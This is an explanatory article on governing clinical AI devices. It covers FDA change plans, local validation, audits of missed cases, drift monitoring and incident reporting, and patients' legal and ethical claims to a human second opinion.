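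UpDoc's plan allows the company to add newly approved insulins, change the default blood sugar target, translate the app into other languages and import readings from new sources. After each change, the software must pass every test, and imported readings must exactly match the same values entered by hand. The dosing calculation must still always give the same dose for the same inputs. The company must also tell users what has changed.

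Extending UpDoc to people with type 1 diabetes would fall outside the plan, because the FDA cleared it only for type 2. So would letting the software choose a treatment plan that a clinician now sets. The FDA warns in its clearance letter that a manufacturer breaks the law if it makes such a major change without a new submission.

The boundary is less obvious for some permitted changes. The FDA's decision summary allows UpDoc to add doses based on the carbohydrates in a meal, which sounds like a new function. The change may be modest, because the company's summary describes this category as expanding options within the dosing logic the FDA already cleared, and the predicate device could already count carbohydrates. Even so, a hospital that approved UpDoc for simple once-a-day insulin should not let carbohydrate-based dosing switch on automatically.

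LLMs make change plans harder to write. No category in UpDoc's plan mentions replacing a language model. If a device relies on another company's model, that company might update the model without the manufacturer's agreement. Covington reports that the FDA is asking how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect such updates. The simplest protection is for the manufacturer to use a fixed version of the model and rerun its tests before moving to a new one, including the tests that check whether the device stays within scope.

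### How a hospital narrows the use further

A hospital doesn't need the FDA's permission to use a device for fewer patients than the label allows. The first step is to find out where the device works locally. Suppose a hospital runs Delivery Date AI on 400 old scans of women whose delivery dates it knows, and wants at least 80% of the predictions to fall within 14 days:

| Scanner | Scans | Within 14 days |
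|---|---|---|
| Newer machines | 360 | 316 (88%) |
| One older machine | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| All | 400 | 340 (85%) |

The program meets the hospital's target overall, but not on the older machine. Only 40 scans came from that machine, so its true figure could be anywhere from about 43% to 75%, but even the top of that range is below 80%. The hospital should exclude the machine, at least until it finds the cause.

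It might also exclude women with a planned caesarean. Their doctors choose the delivery date, so predicting it has little use, and someone could mistake the prediction for the age of the fetus.

Next, the hospital decides who may use the program. It could give access only to named staff who have learned what the predicted date means and where the program failed in the local test. Some manufacturers impose a similar rule. UpDoc's predicate, the d-Nav System, is only for clinicians trained by its maker or by someone the maker trained.

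A written policy is easy to forget on a busy shift, so the hospital should build the limits into its software where it can. Before showing a date, the system could check the woman's age, the number of fetuses, the scanner and whether she already has a reliable due date. It should require someone to confirm that there is only one fetus, because a check that blocks the result only when the record mentions twins would let through a woman whose record leaves the number blank.

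That stricter check will also block some eligible women whose records are incomplete. The hospital could let a senior obstetrician override the check after giving a reason, and review the overrides each month. If most overrides involve the same missing field, staff can fix the form. If doctors are overriding the check to use the program on twins, the hospital has found off-label use that it needs to approve or stop.

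These blocks are harder to build for an LLM. A hospital can give its own LLM tool access to only certain records, restrict it to tasks such as summarising a referral, and prevent it from ordering drugs. It can't easily stop a doctor from typing a patient's symptoms into a general chatbot on her phone. A ban on this will work better if the approved tool is good enough that doctors don't want to use a general chatbot instead.

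## How are errors found once a system is in use?

Staff usually discover an AI system's false alarms during ordinary care, because someone follows up each alarm. They have to look for its misses, which they can do by auditing cases the AI cleared, checking its results against later diagnoses, or comparing them with readings by clinicians who did not see its output. Hospitals can also watch for drift and report injuries to regulators, but the reports seldom show what part the AI played.

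### Why routine records hide misses

The program described earlier screens 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, and finds 90 of them. If doctors order further tests only after an alarm, the hospital's records will contain 90 correct alarms, 495 false ones and no misses, so the program's sensitivity will appear to be 100%. If two of the ten missed patients come back with symptoms within a year, it will appear to be 98% (90 of 92), still well above the true 90%.

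Statisticians call this verification bias. It is worst when the AI clears patients without a clinician's review, but it also arises when a clinician trusts the AI's all-clear and orders no further tests.

### Auditing the cases the AI cleared

In a random audit, a clinician re-examines a sample of the patients the AI cleared. Suppose 10,000 cleared cases contain 20 misses. A clinician who audits 500 of those cases will find one miss on average, and has a 36% chance of finding none.

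A clean audit is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If 300 audited cases show no error, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would come up clean about one time in 20:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

A rate of 1% would mean 100 misses among the 10,000 patients, five times as many as in the example.

These calculations assume that the auditor spots every miss. A radiologist who overlooks 60% of the cancers the AI missed would find only 0.4 on average in the audit of 500. She will find more if she has other evidence besides the original image, such as a colleague's separate reading or the patient's later scans.

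The hospital can also sample more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 2,000 of the cleared cases scored just below the alarm threshold, and 15 of the 20 misses are among them. An audit of 400 cases from this group and 100 of the other cleared cases would find about three misses on average instead of one. To estimate the overall miss rate, the hospital then has to weight the results from the two groups by group size. It should still audit some low-scoring cases, because the software can give a very low score to a case it should have flagged when the patient is of an unfamiliar kind.

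### Later diagnoses and unaided readings

A hospital can also link the AI's results to later diagnoses in its own records or a cancer registry, as breast screening programmes do when they count interval cancers. This covers every patient and does not depend on anyone's reading of the same image. But if follow-up takes two years, the hospital may have replaced the software by the time it learns how well the software worked. Patients who move away drop out of the count, and some diseases diagnosed later will have developed after the AI was used. The hospital also needs to have stored each patient's score and the software version that produced it.

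Unaided readings can reveal errors before later diagnoses are available. A clinician reads a sample of current cases without seeing the AI's output, and someone investigates each disagreement. This can't reveal errors that the clinician and the AI share, and finding those requires an independently established diagnosis. A sensible hospital would use unaided readings for early warning and check them against later diagnoses.

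### How drift shows up

A system can become less accurate without anyone touching the software. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) gives changes in clinical practice, patients, data inputs and health care infrastructure as causes of drift. It adds that user behaviour, workflow and new clinical guidelines can also affect how a system behaves. A hospital can track four things, and the quickest to measure say the least about accuracy:

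| What the hospital tracks | A possible warning | Typical delay | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new scanner produces darker images, or more blood counts are missing | Hours or days | Whether accuracy has changed at all |
| Outputs | The share of patients with an alarm doubles | Days or weeks | Whether the patients or the software changed |
| Override rate | Doctors reject fewer recommendations | Weeks | Whether the AI or the doctors changed |
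| Confirmed accuracy | Later diagnoses reveal more misses | Months or years | What caused the change |

Alarms are easy to count, but the count is a poor guide to how many sick patients a program misses. The program above raises about 58 alarms per 1,000 patients, and chance will move that figure between roughly 44 and 73. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, it would miss three of every ten sick patients instead of one, but the count would drop by just two, too little to notice within that range. If the false alarm rate doubled, the count would pass 100, well above the range.

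The hospital or manufacturer can check an LLM by rerunning a fixed set of test cases on a schedule. Innolitics has proposed doing this every night to detect whether a cloud company has changed the model without notice. A fixed set of cases can't detect a change in the patients, however, so it replaces only part of the monitoring.

### What a falling override rate means

When doctors start overriding the AI less often, a manager may conclude that the AI has improved. It may have, but the doctors may also have stopped checking. The override rate is the share of outputs that were wrong and that the doctor caught, plus the share that were right and that she overturned. With e for the AI's error rate, c for the share of errors she catches and f for the share of correct outputs she overturns:

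$$\text{override rate} = e \cdot c + (1-e) \cdot f$$

The same fall in this rate can have opposite causes:

| | AI's error rate | Errors the doctor catches | Correct outputs she overturns | Override rate | Outputs wrong and uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 60% | 3% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| The AI improves | 5% | 60% | 3% | 5.85% | 2.0% |
| The doctor pays less attention | 10% | 36% | 2.5% | 5.85% | 6.4% |

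The last two rows have the same override rate, but more than three times as many errors reach patients in the last row. To tell the two situations apart, the hospital has to audit a sample of the outputs that doctors accepted, or test the doctors on old cases that include known AI errors.

### Michigan switches off its sepsis alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's committee for clinical AI had the hospital turn off the Epic sepsis model, whose poor accuracy researchers there later documented. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients. Fever had become a much weaker sign of bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising false alerts.

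The problem also occurred outside Michigan. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% after the first COVID-19 cases, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

Michigan's committee caught this drift within weeks, but drift that causes a flood of alerts is the hardest kind to overlook. If the pandemic had instead made the model miss more sepsis, staff would have seen fewer alerts, and the hospital might have taken months to find out.

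### How an AI-related injury is reported

Suppose an AI clears a chest scan that shows a blood clot, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient dies. In the United States, a hospital that learns a device may have contributed to a death must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. The manufacturer generally has 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Clinicians and patients may also report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

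In the EU, the manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority, usually within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. When the manufacturer corrects a problem, it also sends users a field safety notice, which national regulators publish. In the UK, clinicians and patients can report through the Yellow Card scheme, run by the medicines and devices regulator, and manufacturers must also report.

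Each of these systems depends on someone suspecting the AI. The radiologist in the example may well record the clot as her own mistake. Even if she does suspect the software, a single miss isn't obviously a malfunction, because a program with a sensitivity of 90% misses one clot in ten when it works as designed. Only a pattern across many patients would show that the program had got worse.

The American reporting form doesn't help much either. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) objects that the form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for risks specific to AI. The association suggests adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the training data and the hospital's patients. These would make reports more useful, although the treating doctor will rarely have the information to fill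 them in. If the advice came from a general chatbot or from decision support that is not legally a device, the manufacturer may have no duty to report.

### What the reports and recalls show

Published reports indicate what goes wrong but not how often. The review *From model failure to system harm* describes an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described actual harm, 9% consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% near misses. These percentages cannot be used to estimate a patient's risk, because nobody knows how many patients the devices had assessed or how many injuries went unreported.

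Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They matched them to recalls, MAUDE reports and field safety notices from 18 European countries. A recall can mean a software fix or new instructions as well as removal from the market. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%), and half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

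The researchers found no report in either source for 826 of the 903 devices. Those 826 include 22 of the 43 recalled devices, or about half. Some manufacturers may have found the faults through their own testing, which would be to their credit, but a device with no public reports isn't necessarily safe.

The most common problem reported for the recalled devices was how people used them (12 devices), followed by software faults (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10). These categories overlap, and they don't establish that the AI was at fault. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Hardware has more parts that can break, but its failures are also easier to notice than software errors.

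Ren and colleagues also found that manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a published clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. Much of that gap disappeared after statistical adjustment. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and the margins of error overlapped widely. These results suggest, as expected, that devices with a study are recalled less often, but they are weak support for any particular rule.

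### The FDA asks how to monitor AI

A similar worry prompted the FDA's 2025 request. The agency noted that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked what hospitals and companies measure, where they get the data, how they divide the work between human experts and automated monitoring, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. It wanted methods already working at scale in real clinics and proposed no new rules.

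MedTech Dive reports that the comments, of which there were more than 100, conflicted. Manufacturers opposed universal monitoring requirements, and one of their trade groups argued that locked models, which don't change on their own, may not need monitoring after sale. Michigan's experience is a good reason to doubt this, because the patients there changed even though the model didn't.

Hospitals agreed that monitoring is necessary but wanted manufacturers to do it. The American Hospital Association pointed out that rural hospitals especially may lack the staff to do it. It also asked the FDA to exempt clinical decision support, which would leave out some of the software whose errors are hardest to see. Patients asked to be told when AI is involved in their care and when a model changes. They also wanted the FDA to count burdens that seldom appear in the usual metrics, such as extra visits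 and confusion about why a care plan changed.

Finding errors in a clinical AI system that is already in use takes data from both its manufacturer and the hospitals using it. The manufacturer can compare hundreds of hospitals but rarely learns what later happened to a patient, while each hospital has the later diagnoses but too few cases to detect a small change in performance. It therefore makes sense for hospitals to send confirmed outcomes to the manufacturer, and for the manufacturer to tell every hospital what it finds.

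### Less proof before approval, more monitoring afterwards?

In its discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks whether closer monitoring after authorisation could make up for more uncertainty before it. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, this monitoring could include periodic repeats of the original benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs, and checks for drift. The agency also asks who should do this work and, according to Innolitics, whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of it.

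The argument for accepting less evidence before clearance in exchange for monitoring afterwards rests on more than the cost of large studies. Users may ask an LLM questions that nobody thought to include in a study, and the LLM may change when its supplier updates it. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 will rarely appear in a study of 500. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the product, and patients get a useful device sooner. Innolitics expects the FDA to end up with more evidence overall. Even the American Hospital Association, which represents the buyers, favours simpler clearance for companies that submit detailed monitoring plans.

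However, the first patients bear the risk while the evidence is collected. For example, a product might assess 50,000 patients a year and seriously harm one in 1,000 of them because of a fault that a larger study would have found. If the manufacturer recalled it after 458 days, the median in Ren's study, the fault would have seriously harmed about 63 people.

The exchange also relies on monitoring that is worst at finding the most important problems. Repeating the benchmarks won't detect a change in the patients. A clinician who reviews a transcript can spot bad advice but not a symptom the chatbot never asked about, and an AI supervisor may make the same mistakes as the product. An attorney quoted by MedTech Dive thinks the FDA may rely heavily on updates from the companies themselves, which have a reason not to search thoroughly for errors.

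It is also uncertain whether the FDA could enforce the bargain. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) writes that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. She adds that the agency has offered to accept post-sale data for other kinds of device but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

The exchange may suit software that gives low-risk advice. It is hard to justify for software that rules out serious disease, unless the company has already paid for audits of the cases ruled out and agreed to limit the number of patients until the audit results are in.

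The paper received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes one group of comments, in which hospitals and doctors again asked the FDA to make developers responsible for how their products perform. A decision may take a long time. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance followed years later.

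In 2024, the FDA's outside advisers suggested that monitoring could include regular reviews of chat transcripts, error reports to the manufacturer and a central database of errors, RAPS reported. Hospitals could start reviewing transcripts and reporting errors without waiting for the FDA.

### When to pause a system, and what to do next

A doctor can usually disregard an AI output for her own patient, but she may not be able to switch the system off for everyone. The hospital should name someone on every shift who can do so without waiting for a committee or the manufacturer. The manufacturer can correct or withdraw the product everywhere, and the FDA can order a recall if a company won't act on a serious danger. Under the EU AI Act, a hospital that has reason to believe a high-risk system poses a risk will have to suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities.

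A hospital should write down beforehand what would make it pause the software, because once it depends on the software it will be tempted to explain away bad results. Some faults, such as attaching results to the wrong patient, justify stopping immediately. A single missed cancer should lead to an investigation but not necessarily a pause, since even a good test misses some.

The hospital can calculate how many misses in an audit should lead it to pause the system. Suppose it accepts a miss rate of 0.2% among cleared patients, audits 500 of them each quarter, and pauses the system whenever an audit finds four or more misses. If the true rate is still 0.2%, about 2% of audits will cause a needless pause. If the true rate has risen to 1%, each audit has a 73% chance of triggering a pause. A limit of two misses would catch the problem sooner, but about one audit in four would cause a needless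 pause.

A pause is only safe if clinicians can take over the work. In the MASAI trial, AI cut the screen-reading workload by 44%, so a programme that had reduced its staff to match would face nearly 80% more readings if it paused the software. It needs a plan, such as borrowing radiologists from elsewhere or postponing routine appointments. Pausing the software for only one scanner or one group of patients may be enough.

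The hospital then has to find the patients the faulty system has already assessed. Suppose a scanner update raised the share of cleared patients who have a disease the AI missed from 0.2% to 1%, and the AI cleared 6,000 patients before anyone noticed. About 60 of them would have a missed disease, instead of the usual 12. Radiologists would need 500 hours to reread all the scans at five minutes each.

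The hospital can start its review with the patients who stand to lose most from a delay and those whose scores were close to the threshold. If the manufacturer has corrected the software, the hospital can also run it on the stored images and move anyone whose result changes to the front of the queue. It shouldn't rely on the new version to clear the rest, at least until an audit shows that the correction works. Patients with false alarms are usually less urgent because someone has followed them up, but a few may be taking a drug they don't need. The hospital can do all this only if it has recorded which software version and scanner it used for each patient.

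## Do patients have a right to a human second opinion?

Patients can usually ask for a human second opinion on an AI's finding, but few laws require a hospital to provide one. European data protection law offers human intervention only for some decisions that software makes alone, and the right to explanation in the EU AI Act does not cover diagnostic devices. The ethical case for a right to a second opinion is stronger than the legal one. Ploug and Holm (2023) argue for this right in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, though they think another AI could give the opinion.

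### Four claims that people confuse

Suppose an AI reads a man's chest scan, a radiologist agrees with it, and a letter tells him that all is well. He could make four different demands of the hospital:

| His claim | What the hospital would have to do | What he might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| To know | Tell him that AI helped to read the scan | Any way to act on this |
| To refuse | Have a radiologist read the scan without AI | The benefit of the AI, if it is accurate |
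| To have the result explained | Tell him what part the AI played and what led to the result | A check on whether the result is right |
| To have a human reassess the case | Have a clinician look again | A fresh view, if that clinician has seen the AI's answer |

A patient can't refuse an AI he has never heard of, so the other claims depend on his being told that one is in use. Van Kolfschooten (2024) writes that it is unclear in European law whether a patient's right to information obliges clinicians to disclose every use of AI. Ursin and colleagues reported in 2021 that American doctors might have no legal duty to volunteer the information but might have to give it if the patient asked.

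The right to refuse AI does little for a patient who has no alternative. European patients can refuse a procedure because they have a right to physical integrity, but van Kolfschooten points out that this right doesn't guarantee them treatment without AI. If the hospital has no radiologist free to read the scan alone, the man must choose between a scan read with AI and no scan.

A clear explanation can help a patient decide whether to challenge a diagnosis, but it doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis is right. Ploug and Holm think that a patient needs to know how the system uses data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the hospital divides the work between the AI and staff.

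### Ploug and Holm's argument

Ploug and Holm argue from five premises:

1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI will inevitably harm some patients through inaccurate or biased decisions.
3. Other rights, such as informed consent and the right to refuse AI, protect patients less effectively than a second opinion would.
4. A second opinion is an effective protection against some of this harm.
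5. There is no compelling reason not to introduce the right.

They conclude that patients should have a right to a second opinion when AI is involved in their diagnosis. This would be a positive right, so the health service would have to provide the second opinion, not merely allow patients to look for one. They admit that this doesn't follow from the first premise alone. They compare it to informed consent, which is also not strictly implied by a right to autonomy but is a generally accepted way to protect it.

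One objection is that doctors harm patients too, so the second premise doesn't explain why the right should apply only to AI. Ploug and Holm answer that a doctor can explain a diagnosis in terms that suit the patient's worries and the decision she faces, which they regard as a moral task that AI can't yet do. Automation bias and loss of skill also make it less likely that the doctor using the AI has formed her own view. Finally, a locked AI repeats a wrong answer whenever it gets the same data, whereas a doctor who looks again may notice her mistake.

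That last point doesn't fully apply to LLMs, whose answers can change from one run to the next. But Samsel's experiment suggests that asking the same LLM again gives a poor second opinion.

The third premise is convincing. A patient who refuses AI avoids its errors but also gives up its benefits, and fewer patients will want to refuse it as the systems improve. A human second opinion lets her keep the AI's reading and have someone check it.

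The fourth premise is the weakest, because the right to a second opinion protects only people who use it. Patients who get an all-clear have little reason to ask for one, so the right works best against false alarms, which doctors usually investigate anyway. It can't replace audits of the cases the AI cleared. Ploug and Holm claim only that the right prevents some harm, and they agree that the systems themselves still need regulation.

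Whether the fifth premise holds depends largely on cost, and Ploug and Holm leave open when an insurer or health service should pay.

### Does the second opinion have to come from a human?

Ploug and Holm think a second opinion does not have to come from a human. A second AI would cost less than a doctor's time, and it could respond fast enough for emergencies, when there is usually no time to find another doctor. It would have to be substantially independent of the first AI, and they leave what counts as independent to later research. For now they favour letting patients choose between a doctor and an AI, but they say evidence may eventually justify offering only the AI. They also argue that patients should have a right to a decision by AI alone if that is likely to give a better outcome than a decision involving a human.

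Ploug and Holm treat AI as a special case partly because it can't explain a diagnosis as a doctor would, but a second AI has the same shortcoming. If the two systems disagree, nobody can tell the patient why. Ploug and Holm reply that a main purpose of explanation is to protect patients from harm, which a second AI can also do. But by their own account, explanation also helps patients make choices that fit their wider preferences, which a second AI's verdict doesn't do.

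A human second opinion has other advantages. A doctor can examine the patient, ask when the pain began and order a test that nobody had thought of, while a second AI given the same scan has only the information the first one had. A doctor may also be less likely than another AI to repeat the first AI's mistakes, though the evidence on this is mixed. And a doctor can be held accountable for her conclusion, which is Kempt and Nagel's main reason for wanting a human.

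These reasons matter most when the diagnosis is open-ended or leads to a serious choice, such as whether to have an operation. They matter less when software checks a photograph of the retina for a single disease. A well-tested second system might then be more accurate than the available doctor, and a clinician could still explain the result to the patient without reading the image again.

### What patients say they want

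The public seems to want a human involved, but not necessarily one working without AI. *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* (Lewis, Groarke and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,518 adults chosen to represent the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 97% supported a cancer diagnosis by a pathologist with help from AI, while 60% did not support one by AI alone. Support for AI was higher among men and among people who knew more about it. In an earlier survey cited in the paper, 83% of 1,276 men who had had a prostate biopsy were mostly supportive of AI as an aid to professionals.

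These answers suggest that most people would object to a system in which they could never reach a doctor. They don't show how many would ask for a second opinion, since respondents did not have to accept a longer wait, a higher cost or a less accurate reading in return for a human. People answered the survey on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results are older than the publication date suggests. Fewer than a quarter of respondents were even moderately aware that anyone was developing AI for pathology.

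People's answers can change when they have to trade one benefit for another. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. In the healthcare scenarios, the juries preferred a more accurate AI to a more explainable one. Many people also want to be told about AI in their care. In a 2023 survey of American adults cited in the same article, 63% said it was "very true" that being told was important to them.

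### Cost, delay, accuracy and unequal access

Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, heard several objections to patient choice at workshops with 31 developers, pathologists, lawyers, patient representatives and others. Participants discussed the example of software that looks for early signs of oesophageal cancer in cells collected with a swallowed sponge. Some legal and ethical experts said that the National Health Service (NHS) doesn't generally let patients choose how a laboratory analyses their samples, and that it could be unethical to start doing so when resources are short. Pathologists and developers asked why AI should need special rules when other complicated laboratory technology does not. Others replied that it might be unethical to leave patients who distrust AI with no alternative.

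The extra work for doctors depends on how many patients ask for a human second opinion. Suppose a breast screening programme has two radiologists read each of 100,000 women's scans, which makes 200,000 readings. If it switches to AI-supported reading and saves 44% of them, in line with the fall in workload in the MASAI trial, it saves about 88,000 readings. If 2,000 women then ask for another human reading, those readings use up just over 2% of the saving. The programme would lose the whole saving only if nearly nine in ten women asked. A complicated diagnosis takes more time, because the second doctor may need an hour with the patient and her records, but hospitals already spend that time on ordinary second opinions.

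The accuracy objection is more serious. In MASAI's AI group, 1.55 women per 1,000 were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, which would be about three of the 2,000 women who ask. If another radiologist could recognise a third of those cancers on the original images, she would find one, and she might also find a few slower-growing cancers. But if she had the 2% false alarm rate of the first readers in the Danish screening study, she would also recall as many as 40 healthy women.

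Some women would accept that exchange and others would not, which is a reason to tell them the odds rather than refuse the request. If the second opinion disagrees with the AI, the hospital can investigate instead of automatically overruling the AI.

A patient with a suspected stroke can't wait two days for another radiologist, and Yu argues that the rules need exceptions for cases where disclosure or choice would delay urgent treatment. Hospitals would serve these patients better by providing a rapid human check without waiting for a request. Yu also notes that unconscious patients, children and people with dementia may be unable to claim the right themselves, and that relatives, doctors and the hospital may disagree about who should claim it for them.

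A right that patients must claim tends to favour those who are confident, speak the language and know how hospitals work. Hospitals could reduce this inequality by including a phone number and a plain sentence about second opinions in every result letter, translating the letter, and making the second opinion free. They could also send some cases for a human second opinion without waiting for a request, especially from groups for whom the AI has performed less well.

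### GDPR Article 22

In Europe, claims of a right to human involvement usually rest on Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

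The word "solely" excludes most clinical AI. If a radiologist reads the scan with the AI's help and decides what to do, the decision isn't solely automated. This is less clear if she merely approves whatever the software suggests. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. Van Kolfschooten examines what that ruling could mean for medicine, where a diagnostic score could play a similar role. But the case concerned credit, and a hospital would presumably argue that its radiologists exercise real judgement.

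If software does decide alone, Article 22 still allows it in three situations:

| Why the automated decision is allowed | Does Article 22 itself guarantee human intervention? |
|---|---|
| The patient has given explicit consent | Yes |
| The decision is necessary for a contract with her | Yes |
| EU or national law authorises it | No, but that law must include suitable safeguards |

Decisions that use health data are restricted further. They require either the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law, and a contract alone is not enough. In both cases, the patient must have suitable safeguards.

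The right to human intervention is therefore clearest when a patient consents to a diagnosis by software alone. She may express her view, contest the decision and obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation responsible for processing her data. The person who intervenes could be an employee of the same hospital. Article 22 doesn't require this person to be a doctor, to be independent or to read the scan without seeing the AI's result. Ursin and colleagues describe Article 22 as giving a right to a second opinion when a decision is fully automated. This goes beyond the text, and it is even less accurate as a description of patients' rights in general.

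Lawyers also disagree about whether a patient has to invoke Article 22. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, explain that it can be read as a ban that organisations must obey or as a right that the person must claim. Only the ban would be much use to a woman who doesn't know that software cleared her scan.

The participants in Redrup Hill's workshops were unsure whether a report from healthcare AI counts as a "decision" under the UK GDPR. Parliament has since amended the UK GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved. A doctor who signs the AI's reports without looking at them might not count as meaningfully involved.

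### Does the AI Act's right to explanation cover diagnosis?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant impact that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This seems to cover a missed cancer.

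It does not, because the right is also limited to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, according to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which includes the amendments of July 2026. Diagnostic AI is generally high-risk for a different reason: it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment under the Medical Device Regulation, one of the product laws listed in Annex I. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot (2024) therefore conclude in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2024)* that Article 86 does not apply to AI medical devices. Medical devices stayed in Annex I in the negotiations over the 2026 amendments, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

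For most diagnostic AI, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives no right to an explanation, but some descriptions of the law leave this out. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence*, an article about AI for image-based diagnosis, states that people in the EU who receive decisions based on an AI output have a right to an explanation.

Annex III of the AI Act includes some healthcare uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public health services, setting health insurance prices, sorting emergency calls and prioritising patients in an emergency department. The AI Act Service Desk's *Essential Services* gives two examples: software that decides which women are eligible for a screening mammogram, and emergency department software that ranks patients without making a clinical assessment.

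A woman may be able to demand an explanation under Article 86 if software wrongly decides that she isn't eligible for a mammogram, but not if it misses the cancer on her mammogram. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the duty to tell people that they are subject to an AI system also applies only to Annex III systems that make decisions about people or help to make them.

Patients may have a right to an explanation under other laws. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, notes that the GDPR has a right to explanation for automated decisions, and that Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides one. Every EU country also requires informed consent, which entitles patients to enough information to decide about treatment. But an explanation under any of these laws wouldn't oblige anyone to read a patient's mammogram again.

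### Second-opinion laws that already exist

Some countries have given patients a right to a second opinion without any reference to AI. In Germany, people with public health insurance can get one at the insurer's expense before certain planned operations, such as a knee replacement or the removal of the womb. The doctor who recommends the operation must tell them about this right. In Norway, a patient with a doctor's referral can have the specialist health service reassess each condition only once. In England, patients have no legal right to a second opinion, although doctors rarely refuse a request.

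None of these arrangements requires the second doctor to work without AI or to ignore the first AI's result. The German right also wouldn't help the man with the chest scan, because nobody has recommended an operation.

Martha's Rule, which NHS England introduced in 2024, is much faster. It is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after staff did not act on her family's concerns. If a hospital patient is getting worse, the patient, a relative or a member of staff can call for an urgent review by a different team at any hour. NHS England counted 4,906 calls between September 2024 and June 2025, and reported that they led to 241 potentially life-saving interventions, about one for every 20 calls. In September 2025 it announced that the scheme would extend to all acute hospitals in England.

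These figures show that hospitals can provide a human reassessment quickly, and that patients and families sometimes notice what staff have missed. They don't show how many of the patients treated after a call would have received the same treatment a little later without it. If a sepsis model gave a low score to a patient who was plainly getting worse, her family could use Martha's Rule without knowing the model existed. The scheme is NHS policy rather than a right in legislation, and it doesn't cover an outpatient who doubts the reading of a scan.

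### Laws on disclosure and human contact

Several American states have started with notice, and in some cases a route to a person:

| Law | In force since | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 3030 | January 2025 | Messages about a patient's clinical information that generative AI has written must say so and explain how to contact a human | Messages that a licensed clinician has reviewed, and any duty to reassess the case |
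| California's SB 1120 | January 2025 | A licensed clinician must make an insurer's decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary | Diagnosis by the patient's own hospital |
| Texas's SB 1188 | September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must tell patients and review the records it creates | A right to refuse the AI or to have a different doctor look |

Under AB 3030, a patient who gets an automated message about her blood test will learn how to reach a person, but that person might only repeat what the message said.

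*The Right to Explanation in AI* describes section 65 of Quebec's Law 5, which covers health and social services. If a body makes a decision by automated processing alone, it must tell the patient and, if she asks, give the reasons and the main factors. She must also have the chance to put her case to someone who can review the decision. This is closer to a right to human reassessment than anything in the AI Act. But like Article 22 of the GDPR, the section doesn't apply if a clinician takes part in the decision, because the decision is then not exclusively automated.

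### A woman asks for a human reading

Suppose a 58-year-old woman gets an all-clear from a breast screening programme that works like the MASAI trial. She reads in the letter that AI helped to assess her mammogram, so she phones the programme and asks for a human to look at it. No law described above clearly entitles her to this, so the programme must decide what to offer. The following procedure would be reasonable.

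The person who answers the phone should first ask why she is worried. If she has found a lump, she needs an appointment at a breast clinic, because a mammogram can look normal when there is a cancer, and another reading might falsely reassure her. If her sister has just been diagnosed with breast cancer, she may need advice about her own risk, which another reading would not give her, and perhaps more frequent screening.

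A woman with no symptoms should be told that a radiologist has already read her mammogram, but could see the AI's score. She has not had a reading by someone who did not know what the AI had concluded.

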